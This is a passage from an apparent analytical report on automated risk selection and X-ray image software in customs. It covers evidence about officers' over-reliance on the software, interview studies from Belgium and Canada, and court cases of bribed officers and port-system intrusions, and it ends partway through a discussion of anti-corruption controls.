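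A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require CBP to pilot an anomaly-detection algorithm at land ports on the Arizona border and then test it. The pilot's value would depend heavily on whether officers also searched some vehicles that the algorithm had not flagged.

ALERT's *Automated X-ray image interpretation* describes a more gradual approach. After the ACXIS research, a customs team collected and labelled its own X-ray images, trained algorithms on them and ran the algorithms outside normal operations. It planned semi-operational tests for autumn 2023. Running software alongside officers in this way, without showing them its alarms, lets a service compare its results with theirs before the alarms can influence their decisions.

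### Idle scanners and unreliable records

The DHS inspector general, an internal watchdog, audited the same programme in *CBP's detection capabilities at U.S. ports of entry risk missing contraband* (2025). CBP had bought 150 large scanners between 2020 and 2024 but installed only 50. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another 43 were in storage and CBP could not give the status of five. Of 361 scanners already installed, 166 had been out of order at some point between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, some for up to 344 days.

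Problems with CBP's records make it harder to judge the software. FedScoop's *Powerful scanners to spot drugs, weapons at the border* reports that the agency did not track the scanners' performance accurately, and that scanner data could conflict with a port's official traffic figures. An incorrect scan count distorts the find rate. If officers find contraband in 10 of 10,000 scans but the log shows 20,000 scans, the rate appears to be half its true value. If breakdowns are not recorded, managers may blame the software or the officers for a fall in finds that began when a scanner stopped working.

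CBP agreed with all four of the inspector general's recommendations, including better guidance on recording how much officers use each scanner, when it is down and why.

Covert tests avoid some of these difficulties. A tester hides a known item and sees whether officers find it, so the tester knows when they miss it. A 2015 law requires CBP to run risk-based covert tests. The DHS OIG audit *CBP Needs a Comprehensive Process for Conducting Covert Testing and Resolving Vulnerabilities* (2020) examined whether the tests exposed weaknesses and whether CBP then fixed them. HSToday reported that the inspector general found CBP did not plan the tests comprehensively, use the results to address vulnerabilities or share the lessons widely.

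That finding is six years old, and CBP may have improved since. The test process that GAO illustrated in 2019 used false documents and impostors, which tests the officer checking papers but not image alarms. To test those alarms, CBP would have to hide realistic loads in vehicles, including in places the software handles badly.

### Older audits of cargo targeting

CBP's risk scores for cargo have been audited for longer. The Automated Targeting System assesses shipments before they arrive, and Sabatino still described it in 2026 as the means of identifying high-risk ones. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012) explains that the system applied a set of weighted rules to sea cargo.

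In a hypothetical example, a shipment gets 20 points for a new importer, 30 for an unusual route and 15 for a vague description, for a total score of 65. Someone has to decide that the route deserves 30 points. To test that choice, CBP would have to compare how often officers find contraband on unusual and ordinary routes, which means opening some shipments with low scores.

GAO concluded that CBP needed to assess its targeting system regularly. *Supply Chain Security* called for sound procedures and criteria for judging how well the system worked. The advice is still relevant because GAO found a similar gap in the scanner programme 13 years later, but that finding does not establish how CBP tests its targeting today.

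High risk scores also do little good if officers don't act on them. Fox News reported on an older audit of trains entering from Canada and Mexico. CBP policy required officers to scan rail shipments that the automated system flagged as high-risk and to check them for radiation, but officers did not consistently do both. CBP therefore could not be sure it was right to release some of these shipments. Officers may have made too little use of the system, lacked equipment or kept poor records, and each problem would need a different remedy.

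### A train at the Lithuanian border

Lithuania's customs service has up to 30 minutes to analyse a train, which may have around 60 wagons. An analyst working alone would have about 30 seconds per wagon. When all border posts are open, the service has about 1,000 images of lorries and wagons to analyse each day.

Its analysts now use DIRVA, a system that the service built with the Lithuanian company Novian. WTO's *Smarter Screening* describes how it processes a wagon:

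1. DIRVA opens a case when the scan arrives and checks the quality of the image. If the image is unusable, it gives the reason for a new scan.
2. It identifies the type of wagon or road vehicle and selects an algorithm trained for that type.
3. It reads the wagon number from the images, comparing both sides of the wagon where it can, and finds the matching customs declaration. The scanning date provides a further check.
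4. It looks for anomalies, gives a risk score as a percentage and draws a box around any item that may be undeclared.
5. It ranks the wagons by risk.
6. An analyst at headquarters decides whether to order a new scan or a physical inspection.
7. After an inspection, the result goes back into DIRVA, where the service can use it to evaluate the system and train new models.

Much of the time saved comes from the third step. Analysts used to match declarations to wagons by hand, comparing numbers, documents and dates. A mistake could send officers to the wrong wagon while the suspicious one left. DIRVA can make the same mistake if it misreads a number, and an analyst who concentrates on the box in the image may not notice that the declaration belongs to another wagon.

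Ranking also moves attention from some wagons to others. If an analyst has half an hour for 60 wagons and spends three minutes on each of the five with the highest scores, the other 55 get about 16 seconds each, compared with 30 seconds under an even split. This is a good use of the time if the ranking is right, but if a wagon with contraband ranks fortieth, the analyst has about half as long to spot it. The time that DIRVA saves on paperwork may make up for this, but only a timed comparison would show how far.

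The service signed the contract in October 2023, according to the official award notice, Tenders Electronic Daily's *Dirbtiniu intelektu grįstos automatinės rentgeno vaizdų analizės sistemos sukūrimo ir garantinės priežiūros* (2023). Development and introduction took about two years and cost about €2.2 million, including maintenance. Analysts tried pilot versions before full deployment, and users then had a week of training.

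Public hit rates and false-alarm rates for DIRVA are hard to find. The service has much of the data needed to measure how officers use it, because the database stores the algorithm's output, the analyst's actions and the inspection results. It could calculate, for example, how often analysts reject a high score or open a wagon with a low one. But only opened wagons produce inspection results, so the records cannot show what was in the rest.

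### Results reported by India and Cameroon

Indian customs began developing its own image-analysis system in 2022. *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes models that classify the goods, locate objects, check whether a load is uniform and predict its weight. A separate risk system selects which cargo to scan. Officers receive the models' results while they analyse the image, and mark it "suspicious" or "not suspicious".

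Officers see the software's results while reading an image, so the service has no independent human judgment to compare with them. If the officer and the software both mark an image as safe, the record cannot show whether the officer searched it or just accepted the software's result.

The three officials report that detection has become more accurate and the "hit rate" has risen, but they give no figures. They use "hit rate" to mean the share of the models' predictions that lead officers to an irregularity. This rate can rise while the system catches less. Suppose a model flags 100 containers and officers find irregularities in 20, a rate of 20%. With a stricter threshold, it flags 20 containers and officers find irregularities in 10. The rate rises to 50%, but 10 irregular containers that would have been caught before now go through. The rate also depends on the officers, because a correct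 prediction doesn't count as a hit if nobody opens the container.

The article's examples are more concrete: firecrackers in a consignment of miscellaneous items, cosmetics among garments, and cigarettes in a load declared as air fresheners. They show that the system can help detect ordinary smuggling, but because the service chose them, they don't show how typical such successes are.

Customs at Douala credits scan images with almost 90% of corrected declarations, but this figure is similarly difficult to interpret. Pekassa Nsangou (2026), in *Scanner inspection of containers*, argues that without the images, corrections would probably have been slower, less targeted and possibly less effective. That is plausible, but officers might have found some of the same fraud from the invoice or by opening the container, and the port has too few unscanned containers for a fair comparison. The figure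 also combines the effects of the scanner, the anomaly-detection software and the inspector, so it does not show what the software added.

Pekassa Nsangou acknowledges weaknesses including dependence on a private operator, congestion when equipment fails and the need to keep training image analysts. He also mentions a "scanners crisis" in the first quarter of 2026, when technical or contractual failings disrupted the port. If scanning stopped for part of that time, Cameroon Customs could compare the corrections made with and without images. It would have to allow for the disruption, because officers facing a queue may inspect less carefully.

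### Why seizures cannot show misses

Most of the published results are counts or weights of what officers found. Seizures rise when officers catch a larger share of contraband, but also when smugglers send more of it. If smugglers send 1,000 loads one year and 2,000 the next, and officers seize 300 and then 400, seizures rise by a third even though the share caught falls from 30% to 20%. A customs service knows how many loads it seized but not how many were sent, so it cannot calculate that share.

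The weight of drugs seized is even less stable, because a few large loads can dominate the total. Sabatino told Congress that officers at one bridge in Laredo found nearly 2,000 pounds (roughly 900 kg) of methamphetamine in one lorry in November 2025. In the portal figures above, the average lorry seizure contained about 280 kg of drugs and the average passenger-vehicle seizure at least 23 kg.

Seizures are still useful for confirming that a method can work, providing training images and helping investigators follow a network. Compared with the number of inspections, they also show how much work each find takes.

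### Figures that would reveal over-reliance

To find out whether officers rely too much on the software, a customs service has to look at cases where the software was wrong and the officer had a chance to notice. The table lists the most useful figures and what the accounts from CBP, India and Cameroon contain.

| Figure | What it would help to show | In those accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband found in random checks of released goods | How much the software and officer both missed | No |
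| Overrides and what officers then found | Whether officers' own judgment adds anything | No |
| Misses and overrides by port | Where practice differs | No |
| Share of software flags that were right | How much work each find takes | India reports a rise, without figures |
| Scans and seizures | How active the service is | CBP gives both |

CBP has come closest to the first of these with another measure, the estimated share of private vehicles at land borders whose occupants complied with the law. The 2019 GAO report includes results for this measure. A sound estimate requires checks on people whom nobody suspects, and CBP could use the same checks to see what its image readers and software had missed.

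Random checks need large numbers when contraband is rare. If officers open n released vehicles at random and find nothing, the highest rate of contraband that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is about

3 ÷ n

After 300 clean checks, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, 5 of the 7,490 without an alarm carried contraband, or about 0.07%. Officers would have to open about 4,500 such vehicles and find no contraband before they could rule out a rate that high. Random checks can therefore measure missed duty fraud fairly well, but for drugs and weapons a service will learn more from covert tests or projected images.

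Overrides are easier to study because officers already make them in their normal work. Suppose officers open 100 green-channel consignments on their own suspicion and find fraud in 5, while 500 random checks in the same channel also find fraud in 5. The officers' rate is 5%, compared with 1% for random checks, so they evidently detect risks that the software misses. If overrides then become rare after a new system arrives, while random checks find more fraud than before, officers have probably begun to defer too much. If overrides find fraud no more often than random checks, the service loses little when officers follow the software.

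Even then, an expert who did not handle the case should examine the image from each miss without the alarms and judge whether the item was visible. If it was, the officer could have caught the software's mistake. If dense cargo hid it completely, more vigilance would not have helped, and the miss suggests a problem with the scanner or the selection.

Results by port would show whether a problem is local. Hassan asked CBP for the share of drug seizures at each land port that involved scanners, over five years. However, a port could report 100% simply because officers look for drugs only in the vehicles they scan. Smugglers also choose where to cross. GAO found that CBP's plans for new portals left out nine passenger crossings with 38% of the southwest border's passenger traffic, including the two busiest. If smugglers move to those crossings, seizures may fall at the ports with new portals,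 and the portals may appear to have deterred smuggling.

CBP could make a fairer comparison while it rolls out its scanners. In February 2025, 101 of its 153 planned scanners were still in planning, design or construction, and it expected the last to be ready in December 2029. CBP could choose at random which ports with scanners get image alarms first, then compare covert-test results, referrals and overrides between ports with and without the alarms.

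## Interviews with officers and observation of their work

Customs records probably won't show that an officer wanted to inspect a container but had no power to do so. Researchers can learn about such cases by interviewing officers and watching them work. In two detailed studies of this kind, one from Belgium and one from Canada, officers said they had lost much of their say over what to open.

### How Belgian customs divided up inspections

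Lenjou (2025), in *Customs at a Distance and Abstract Police*, reports on three months of fieldwork in the Belgian customs administration. She visited all its central and regional departments and spoke with more than 70 officers. She also interviewed 39 people inside and outside customs, including police, companies, independent experts and staff of European institutions. The interviews dealt broadly with undervaluation, drug trafficking and the illicit tobacco trade, and she did not try to measure trust in any particular software.

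Inspectors told her that they used to run the whole process. They chose the goods, decided when and where to inspect them, and did the inspection. Belgium introduced electronic declarations in 2007, and the work now passes through several departments:

1. Analysts in Brussels assess risks for the whole country and turn them into risk profiles.
2. When a declaration matches a profile, the system sends it to one of seven customs regions.
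3. A regional control team refines the proposed inspection.
4. A control room schedules it according to the staff available. Its staff usually avoid looking at the risk profile.
5. A frontline officer goes to the goods, inspects them and fills in a feedback form.

The officer who opens the container has therefore chosen neither the container nor the time, and may not know why anyone suspects it.

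### What officers lost and what they kept

One interviewee told Lenjou, "We have lost our touch," and added that frontline staff do "what the computer says". A regional director similarly said that some officers felt unable to use their expertise, and that they could no longer inspect goods they distrusted unless the inspection was scheduled.

This last restriction is the most serious for security, because it could stop an officer from acting on a suspicion about goods that the software has not flagged. However, the clearest description comes from a director, and Lenjou does not report how often the restriction prevents an inspection. The interviewee who spoke of having "lost our touch" blamed European rules for ending officers' own selection of what to inspect. But Lenjou summarises the EU's customs code as saying that inspections should be based primarily on risk analysis, which seems to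 leave room for inspections on other grounds. Spain works under the same code, and its inspectors can open goods that the system placed in a lower channel. The restriction may therefore come more from how Belgium organised the work than from EU law.

The Belgian system still uses local knowledge, and the regional control teams exist partly to supply it. A member of one team said that being close to the frontline helped them know the area, the people and the way they worked. But a team can only refine the selections it receives, so its local knowledge may not help much with goods that no profile has flagged.

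Staff at every level described frontline inspection as one of the hardest jobs in the administration, because officers have to apply rules on safety, health, sanctions and duties that change every few months. One central official said that the customs tariff starts with donkeys and ends with works of art, and that inspectors deal with everything in between. Belgian officers seem to have lost some of their skill in choosing which goods to inspect, while needing more legal and technical knowledge to check them.

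### Split duties as a protection against bribery

Several officers thought the division of work made bribery harder. The interviewee who complained about losing touch also said that a gang would now have to bribe "the entire verification process".

Splitting the work among analysts, planners and inspectors probably gives less protection than that suggests. A smuggler may need only one person to let a container through, such as an analyst who weakens a profile, a planner who never schedules the inspection, or an inspector who opens the doors and reports nothing. The split helps mainly because each person knows less about the container and the smuggler cannot easily tell who will inspect it. However, IT staff in Madagascar got around a similar protection.

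In a study of corruption at Rotterdam, the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) found that customs officers remain vulnerable because they know the procedures, have access to the systems and can use their discretion. It also argues that tougher enforcement makes corruption more important to traffickers, who use it to get past container screening and move drugs out of the port. Splitting duties may therefore shift the pressure towards whoever controls selection. The Belgian interviewee called selection the most exposed service, and some of the criminal cases in the next section involve selection staff.

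### Feedback that analysts cannot use

Analysts in Brussels told Lenjou that inspectors' feedback sometimes had too little detail to show whether a profile worked. They wanted to know whether the goods complied and why. Incomplete or contradictory feedback can make the next risk model less accurate by giving it false or uninformative labels.

Suppose a profile selects frozen fish from one exporter because analysts suspect drugs inside the refrigeration units. Officers inspect 40 containers and report all of them as compliant, but in 30 cases they checked only the fish and the certificates. The analyst sees 40 inspections that found nothing and may drop the profile, even though officers checked the refrigeration units in only 10 of them.

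Frontline officers, for their part, complained that they often did not know why the system had selected the goods. The two complaints are connected, because an officer who has not heard about the refrigeration units has no reason to open one or mention it on the form. Inspectors in Madagascar likewise recorded more fraud when they received specific comments.

Time pressure makes this worse. The control room allots a fixed time to each inspection, which has to cover driving to the site and finding the goods. Officers also have to follow three feedback procedures, depending on the type of declaration. Some central staff said the forms did not convey the difficulties officers faced. They learned more from informal contact, for instance while preparing large operations together.

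When Canada's customs service began introducing a new cargo system around 2011, it required officers to record how they had searched a lorry, how many boxes they had opened and what they had found. An analyst could use such notes to tell a full search from a glance at the first pallet. But every extra field takes up inspection time, and a rushed officer may fill it in carelessly. A short form that names the suspicion and has a box for whether the officer checked it would probably be more useful than a long general one.

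### Discretion at Canadian land crossings

An older Canadian study, *The Micro-Politics of Border Control* (Côté-Boucher, 2013), draws on interviews in 2010 and 2011 with 32 border officials at five land crossings in Quebec and Ontario. Most were officers who dealt with lorries and their cargo. The fieldwork predates current image alarms and machine learning, but the officers already worked with automated release and central risk scoring.

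Until 1997, drivers queued at an office with their papers, and clearing a lorry took at least 45 minutes. With electronic declarations, one officer reviewed the shipment on a screen before it arrived, and another made the final decision at the booth in about 30 seconds. Officers estimated that software recommended 40% to 60% of shipments for release because the importer had a good record. It sent only about 2% of these for random inspection. Côté-Boucher noticed that the system's recommendations could be self-confirming, since a company with a clean record had little chance of losing it.

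The law allowed officers to search on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the one that governs most enforcement powers, and the officer at the booth could overrule the recommendation to release. But officers had less and less opportunity to act on their suspicions. Unloading one lorry could take six hours and fill most of the inspection dock, and at one crossing only 20% of the dock doors worked. One officer said lorries selected by the systems, many at random, took up so much of the dock that inspectors sent few there because of their own doubts.

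Random inspections that help a model learn can leave officers with fewer inspections to choose themselves. A customs service that sets aside some inspections for random selection would need to plan for this.

### Loss of skill

Côté-Boucher describes these changes as deskilling, meaning that officers lose skills when software or other staff take over the tasks that required them. Officers had learned by seeing the goods and the driver together. When customs moved some of the screen work to distant offices, staff there had to assess goods they had never handled. An officer at a small rural crossing, used to three or four local products, began reviewing shipments that entered the country hundreds of kilometres away. He found shoes declared at about $1 a pair. The price looked absurd, so he and his colleagues referred such shipments for inspection until they learned such prices could be genuine.

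The software also gave some officers new ways to use their judgment. Each larger crossing had a targeter, an officer who could mark a company or product for later inspection. If an officer distrusted a driver but a search found nothing, the targeter could look into the company and flag its next shipment. Before such systems, the officer could only hope to catch the driver another time. But the agency was moving this work to a national centre, and officers feared that staff there would not know the local trade.

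The cases that automation left to officers were often complicated, involving special rules for particular goods or companies. One officer said that with so many programmes, two colleagues at neighbouring desks could reach different decisions. Training had not kept up, and some officers learned a new system by telephone from trainers who could not answer their questions. Many officers also came to describe their job as law enforcement, a shift that *Border Frictions*, Côté-Boucher's later book, traces from the 1990s onwards.

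*Border security meets black mirror*, a later article about perceptions of technology around the Windsor crossing in Ontario, goes further and concludes that risk technologies ultimately leave officers unable to ask questions, look for signs of deception or base decisions on anything except the databases. That is a strong conclusion to draw from interviews. To test it, researchers would have to observe how often a driver's answers changed an officer's decision.

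### Officers' confidence in their own judgment

Many of the Canadian officers had little trust in the software. Drivers who passed background checks could carry a card from FAST, a trusted-trader programme, but officers said they questioned these drivers as usual. "It just means that they haven't been caught," one explained. Their caution was reasonable, because customs rechecked members only every five years and a new criminal record could take up to two years to appear in the police database. An earlier report by Canada's auditor general also found that officers sometimes ignored the risk scores of sea containers and relied on their own reading of the data.

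Côté-Boucher argues that discretion had become a "social wage", a form of status that partly made up for the influence officers had lost. At one crossing that had lost its screen work, officers argued about whether to confiscate the FAST cards of drivers caught with an undeclared bottle of alcohol or carton of cigarettes. If officers' standing depends on their judgment, they have a reason to rate that judgment highly, even when they answer honestly. *Of “old” and “new” ways* reports that officers also disagreed about the value of intelligence, technology and interviewing skills. A few quotations therefore cannot represent them all.

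The interviews are good evidence of what the work is like. If several officers independently say that the dock is too full to take their own referrals, the problem very likely exists, and a researcher can check by visiting the dock. The interviews also reveal officers' reasons for their decisions, which customs databases seldom record.

These studies cannot show how often officers or software are wrong, because nobody checked a sample of decisions against what the lorries contained. One Canadian officer considered loads of used rags low-risk because he had searched so many without finding anything. Even if he had opened 1,000 of them at random and found nothing, the true rate of contraband could still be as high as 0.3%. That is higher than the 0.2% assumed for all traffic in the earlier example, so even 1,000 clean searches could not show that rags were safer than average.

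### Recent accounts of image software

It is hard to find recent interviews that ask customs officers directly whether they trust image or risk software. Mikuriya and Cantens drew on a 2019 survey that 60 customs administrations answered, but headquarters may answer differently from an inspector at the dock.

CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) includes an interview with a training official at Chilean Customs. She said officers had reservations when the service introduced simulation training but came to accept it as they gained experience. This is weak evidence about trust in image alarms because the reservations concerned a training method, the official was speaking for her staff, and CASRA sells the training.

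In the airport experiment on miscues, all three groups of screeners rated their trust in the software at about 3 on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between them. Yet the group whose false alarms were all miscues accepted far fewer false alarms than the group without miscues, so trust ratings again did not reflect behaviour.

The separation of tasks that Lenjou describes may soon spread further into scan reading. IATA (2025), the airlines' trade association, published slides from a September 2025 presentation that describe a border agency's plan to move image analysis from multi-skilled officers at each port to a network of specialists, with AI assistance. The slides are labelled "draft" and are not government policy. Specialists would get more practice at reading images, but they would depend on someone else's notes to learn what was in the container.

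### Over-reliance and obedience

An officer who "does what the computer says" may trust it too much or may have no choice. The term "over-reliance" fits only officers who could have decided differently. Applying it to the others would blame them for a restriction that managers imposed.

Suppose an officer notices fresh welding on a container that the software rated low-risk, and the container leaves without an inspection. At least three explanations are possible, and each needs a different remedy.

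| Why the officer did not open it | Problem | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The officer could have opened it but assumed the low score was right | Over-reliance | Practice with cases where the software is wrong |
| The rules let officers open only assigned goods | Obedience | A quick way to request an inspection |
| The officer had the power, but the dock was full | Lack of capacity | Dock time reserved for officers' choices |

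Customs data may look the same in all three cases, with the officer always agreeing with the software. More training would do little to help the second officer, who could find warnings about automation bias insulting. A right to override the software would do little to help the third.

A customs service could separate these problems with a small trial. A region that makes 100 inspections a week could reserve five for goods that frontline officers propose, and the regional control team would make the final choice. Officers could add inspections but not cancel them, which would limit the risk of bribery because smugglers usually pay to avoid an inspection. Managers would still need to watch for officers who threatened honest traders with inspections.

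After a year, the region could compare the finds from about 260 such inspections with those from random checks. If officers proposed almost nothing, managers would need to ask whether the officers lacked time or had stopped looking for suspicious goods themselves.

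## Cases of bribery, intrusion and deliberate deception

An officer who lets a flagged car through may have made an honest mistake or taken a bribe, and customs records alone rarely show which. Criminal investigators can search phones, trace payments and question accomplices. Court cases are therefore the best evidence of deliberate attacks on selection, although they include only attacks that were discovered.

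### A selection officer at Rotterdam

In July 2017, a Rotterdam court sentenced the customs officer Gerrit G. to 14 years in prison for letting cocaine through the port. He worked in the department that selects containers for screening before they arrive. DutchNews' *Corrupt customs officer jailed for 14 years for pivotal role in Rotterdam* (2017) reports that he took his clients' consignments out of the system in return for 7.5% of the drugs' value.

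One officer could cancel a container's selection for inspection, and any check on cancellations evidently failed to stop him. Colleagues on the quay who did their own work perfectly would still have had no reason to open those containers.

A court convicted a former customs officer at Rotterdam port over two shipments, in November 2014 and April 2015, that held 3,400 kg of cocaine in total, according to NL Times' *Former customs officer gets 14 years for drug trafficking at Rotterdam port* (2017). The case came to light after 400 kg was found in a container from Brazil. DutchNews' *There are more corrupt customs officials at Rotterdam port* (2015) adds that investigators also connected him with 3,000 kg that the authorities had seized in November 2014. He had admitted letting through at least five shipments, but the court apparently convicted him only over the two that the authorities had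 caught, since those amounts add up to the total in the conviction.

G. received the 14-year sentence at first instance and appealed. His lawyer said that criminals had forced G. to let the containers pass, and that G. asked for money once he saw he had no choice, according to NL Times' *Corrupt customs officer to appeal against drug trafficking sentence* (2017). This claim helps the defence, but threats are a real possibility, and higher pay would not protect an officer from them. Staff who control selection also need a safe way to report threats.

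An insider can help smugglers without changing any risk score or inspection channel. TaxLive reports that the same court sentenced a woman who worked for Rotterdam customs to 43 months in prison for selling data from the computer system, which helped drug shipments. A manager who looked only for altered selections would miss this kind of sale.

### Officers who overrode alerts in California

Jesse Garcia, a CBP officer at the Tecate crossing in California, let cars carrying drugs through his lane for a group linked to the Sinaloa Cartel. He told the traffickers which lane he would be working in and swapped duties to work in lanes where he was not scheduled. He also sometimes falsely claimed that technical problems had prevented checks, despite mandatory alerts from the system, according to HSToday's *Ex-CBP Officer Sentenced for Opening His Inspection Lane to Cartel Drug Smugglers*.

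Garcia received at least $10,000 for each vehicle. He pleaded guilty to nine counts and admitted helping to bring in at least 477 kg of fentanyl, methamphetamine and cocaine. FreightWaves' *Ex-CBP officer used emoji code to let 477 kilos of Sinaloa Cartel* (2026) reports that prosecutors announced his nine-year sentence in August 2026. Diego Bonillo, an officer at the Otay Mesa crossing, received a 15-year sentence in November 2025. He had let at least 15 vehicles enter without inspection, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Customs and Border Protection Officer Sentenced for Allowing Drug-Laden Vehicles* (2025).

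Better software does little to stop an officer who wants to ignore it, as one incident shows. In February 2024, Garcia admitted a driver whom the system had flagged as high-risk. He said the alert had arrived late, but prosecutors said an audit of his computer showed that it had reached him 55 seconds before he let her in (Los Angeles Times, *Louis Vuitton clothes and Vegas hotels*, 2024). Officers later arrested her with methamphetamine in the car.

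The alert was right and came in time, but the override rule failed because it let Garcia release the car on his own word. Requiring a supervisor to clear such alerts would have made this harder, but it would also have caused delays whenever the supervisor was busy or the equipment really had failed.

### Intruders in port systems

Outsiders can also look for the information they need in the systems of ports and shipping companies. In 2013, Belgian and Dutch police announced that drug traffickers had hired hackers to break into systems at Antwerp that controlled the movement and location of containers. Europol's director warned about such attacks in the BBC's *Police warning after drug traffickers' cyber-attack* (2013).

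Shipping companies discovered the intrusion and called the police, who seized about a ton each of heroin and cocaine, according to SecurityWeek's *Drug Traffickers Hacked Shipping Systems to Track Large Drug Shipments* (2013). Fifteen people were awaiting trial in October 2013, according to EU Reporter's *Police warning after drug traffickers' cyber-attack* (2013). These reports are good evidence of the intrusion, but they do not establish who was guilty.

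In a later case, a Dutch appeals court sentenced a 44-year-old man to seven years in prison for helping traffickers get into port networks in 2020 and 2021 (Onat, *Dutch Court Jails Hacker Seven Years for Rotterdam and Antwerp Port Cocaine*, January 2026). The intruders kept their access for months. The court also convicted him of helping to fabricate transport documents and records in Portbase, the Dutch port logistics platform, according to Port Technology's *Dutch court jails hacker over port cocaine smuggling* (2026).

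Much of the evidence came from Sky ECC, an encrypted messaging service that police dismantled in 2021. OCCRP's *Inside Job* describes a hacker who was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2022 for similar offences. This may be the same man's sentence before his appeal, so the two reports should not count as separate cases.

The controls that failed in these cases protected port and company systems, and none of the accounts describes intruders changing a customs risk profile. But customs software depends on data from those systems, so a false transport record could cause a risk model to produce a wrong result even if the model works as designed. Customs services therefore need to know when a record changed and which user account changed it, even if another organisation runs the database.

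### Traders with ordinary-looking goods

A trader can deceive customs without bribing anyone or breaking into a computer. The DEA's *Operator of Sham Produce Companies Sentenced to Federal Prison for Cocaine Importation* reports that a court imprisoned the operator of sham produce companies for importing cocaine and laundering money, in a case brought by federal prosecutors in Georgia. The conviction confirms that traffickers use apparently ordinary trade as cover, but it does not show what score the targeting software gave the companies or whether an officer relied on that score.

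The control at risk here is the trader's record, because a front company may have a clean one. Random inspections don't depend on it.

Researchers have deceived X-ray detection models in tests. No confirmed case of this at a border appears to be public, and none of the convictions above involved it. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because deceived software raises no alarm and any later seizure would look like an ordinary detection error. Customs services can have specialists test their models privately so that smugglers don't learn the results.

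For now, bribery and false papers are much better documented threats than attacks on image models. Once Gerrit G. had removed a container from selection, a more accurate model would have made no difference.

### How central selection changes the risk of bribery

When each inspector chooses which goods to open, a smuggler has many people to try to bribe. Central selection takes that choice away from most of them. If a port has 50 inspectors and a computer assigns containers to them at random, a smuggler who has bribed one inspector has only a 2% chance that this inspector will get a given container.

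Someone who can cancel a selection is far more valuable to a smuggler, who then needs no help from an inspector. Central selection leaves fewer people to watch, but each of them can do more harm. In Belgium, for example, analysts in Brussels write risk profiles for the whole country, so one altered profile could affect all seven customs regions.

Europol described a similar shift in ports in an April 2023 report with the ports of Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg/Bremerhaven. According to eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports* (2023), the report shows that corruption plays a key role in the infiltration of ports. Traffickers traditionally bribed many port workers, company staff and officials, but according to HSToday, the misuse of container reference codes, which the report examined, requires only one corrupt person.

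Europol found that stolen port logistics codes were misused in both automated and conventional terminals. According to its text in PortNews, automation can make it harder for traffickers to build a network of bribed port workers, and stolen codes then offer them an alternative. These codes are not customs risk profiles, so the comparison with automated customs selection is limited. Still, a customs service that automates selection should expect bribery to shift towards the people and accounts that control the automated system.

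### Why the frequency is unknown

These cases show that each kind of failure can happen, but convictions, like seizures, cannot be used to measure how common it is. A country that convicts 5 of its 10 corrupt officers records the same number of convictions as one that convicts 5 of 50, although the second has five times as many corrupt officers.

Researchers have struggled to fill this gap. In a 2020–2021 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a speaker discussed a study of crime in Rotterdam's port that researchers had failed to complete. They could not validate indirect information, partly for lack of sources and records. The main reason given was that several organisations had refused to cooperate.

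### Split duties

Splitting the work helps most when two people must agree before goods lose a flag. It helps much less when each person can release the goods alone. Suppose 2% of staff would take a bribe, and two people handle a container independently. If either can release it, the chance that at least one is corruptible is

1 − 0.98² = 0.0396

or about 4%. If both must approve the release, the chance that both are corruptible is

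0.02² = 0.0004

or 0.04%. The two arrangements employ the same number of people, but one is about a hundred times safer on this measure.

The calculation assumes that colleagues do not corrupt one another. According to The Straits Times' *Jail for man who bribed 4 Certis officers over $9k* (2026), a port worker smuggling cigarettes in Singapore bribed several contracted security officers. Prosecutors said that one of them, whose case is pending, put the smuggler's request to a colleague. That colleague later pleaded guilty to corruption. Two people who work the same shifts and know each other well are a weaker safeguard than two who work apart.

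After such problems at Rotterdam, Dutch customs initiated KPMG's *De beheersing van corruptierisico's door de Douane in de Rotterdamse haven* (2021), a study of how it managed corruption risks in the port. The government said in a letter to the Tweede Kamer that customs wanted a proper compliance function, including monitoring, because criminals' methods kept changing. A control that worked well five years ago may therefore need to be tested again.

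### Access logs

A log records which account viewed or changed a case, and when. It can disprove an excuse afterwards, as it did with Garcia's alert, but in that case it didn't stop the car. Somebody has to review the log soon enough to act on it, and the reviewer should not be anyone whose actions it records. Customs also needs to log who looks up a consignment, since insiders can sell information without changing a selection. Even a complete log identifies only an account, which an intruder or a colleague may have used.

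Logs can reveal unlikely patterns too. Prosecutors said one driver had crossed 32 times at Otay Mesa, five of them through Bonillo's lane. Her other 27 crossings went through the lanes of 25 other officers. If all 26 officers had been equally likely to meet her each time, a particular officer would have had about a 0.7% chance of meeting her at least five times.

An unusual pattern like this is a good reason to begin an inquiry but poor grounds for punishing anyone, because a service searching its records would look at every officer. With 26 officers, there is roughly a one in six chance that at least one would meet the driver five times or more by luck. Across thousands of regular drivers, such a search would throw suspicion on many honest officers. In Bonillo's case, prosecutors also had phone evidence that the driver carried drugs and contacted accomplices on the days she used his lane,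 but not on other days.

Simple comparisons produce fewer false suspicions. 10News reported that Bonillo once had to refer a driver to secondary inspection but did not make sure the car went there, a failure prosecutors alleged was deliberate. A system could match each referral with an arrival in secondary inspection and raise an alarm within minutes if no car appeared. GasyNet applied the same principle in Madagascar when it compared its own list with cleared goods.

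### Random reassignment

Moving officers between lanes at short notice makes it harder for a smuggler to plan ahead. An unplanned change of lane defeated one such plan at Tecate in April 2021, according to prosecutors' account in the Los Angeles Times. A driver joined Garcia's lane although the other one was empty. Staff told her to use the empty lane, and officers there found dozens of kilograms of cocaine and methamphetamine.

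The protection disappears if officers can swap duties freely, as Garcia did, or pass on word of their new assignments in time. A service can still allow swaps for ordinary reasons but require a supervisor to approve them and keep a record of who asked.

Longer-term reassignments can also fail, because a smuggler may still have the officer's telephone number. The Singaporean officer who pleaded guilty had moved from the port to a land checkpoint in July 2023. Several months later, the smuggler contacted her and asked for cursory checks on his vehicles.

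### Unannounced re-inspection

A second team can open goods after the first officer has released them, and this worked in Garcia's case because Garcia did not control the second check. In August 2023, Garcia admitted a car at Tecate, and the same day, agents at a checkpoint further inland found 216 kg of cocaine and nearly 4 kg of fentanyl in it.

How well this works depends on which goods the second team opens. If it re-inspects a share r of them at random, the chance of opening at least one of n protected consignments is

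1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

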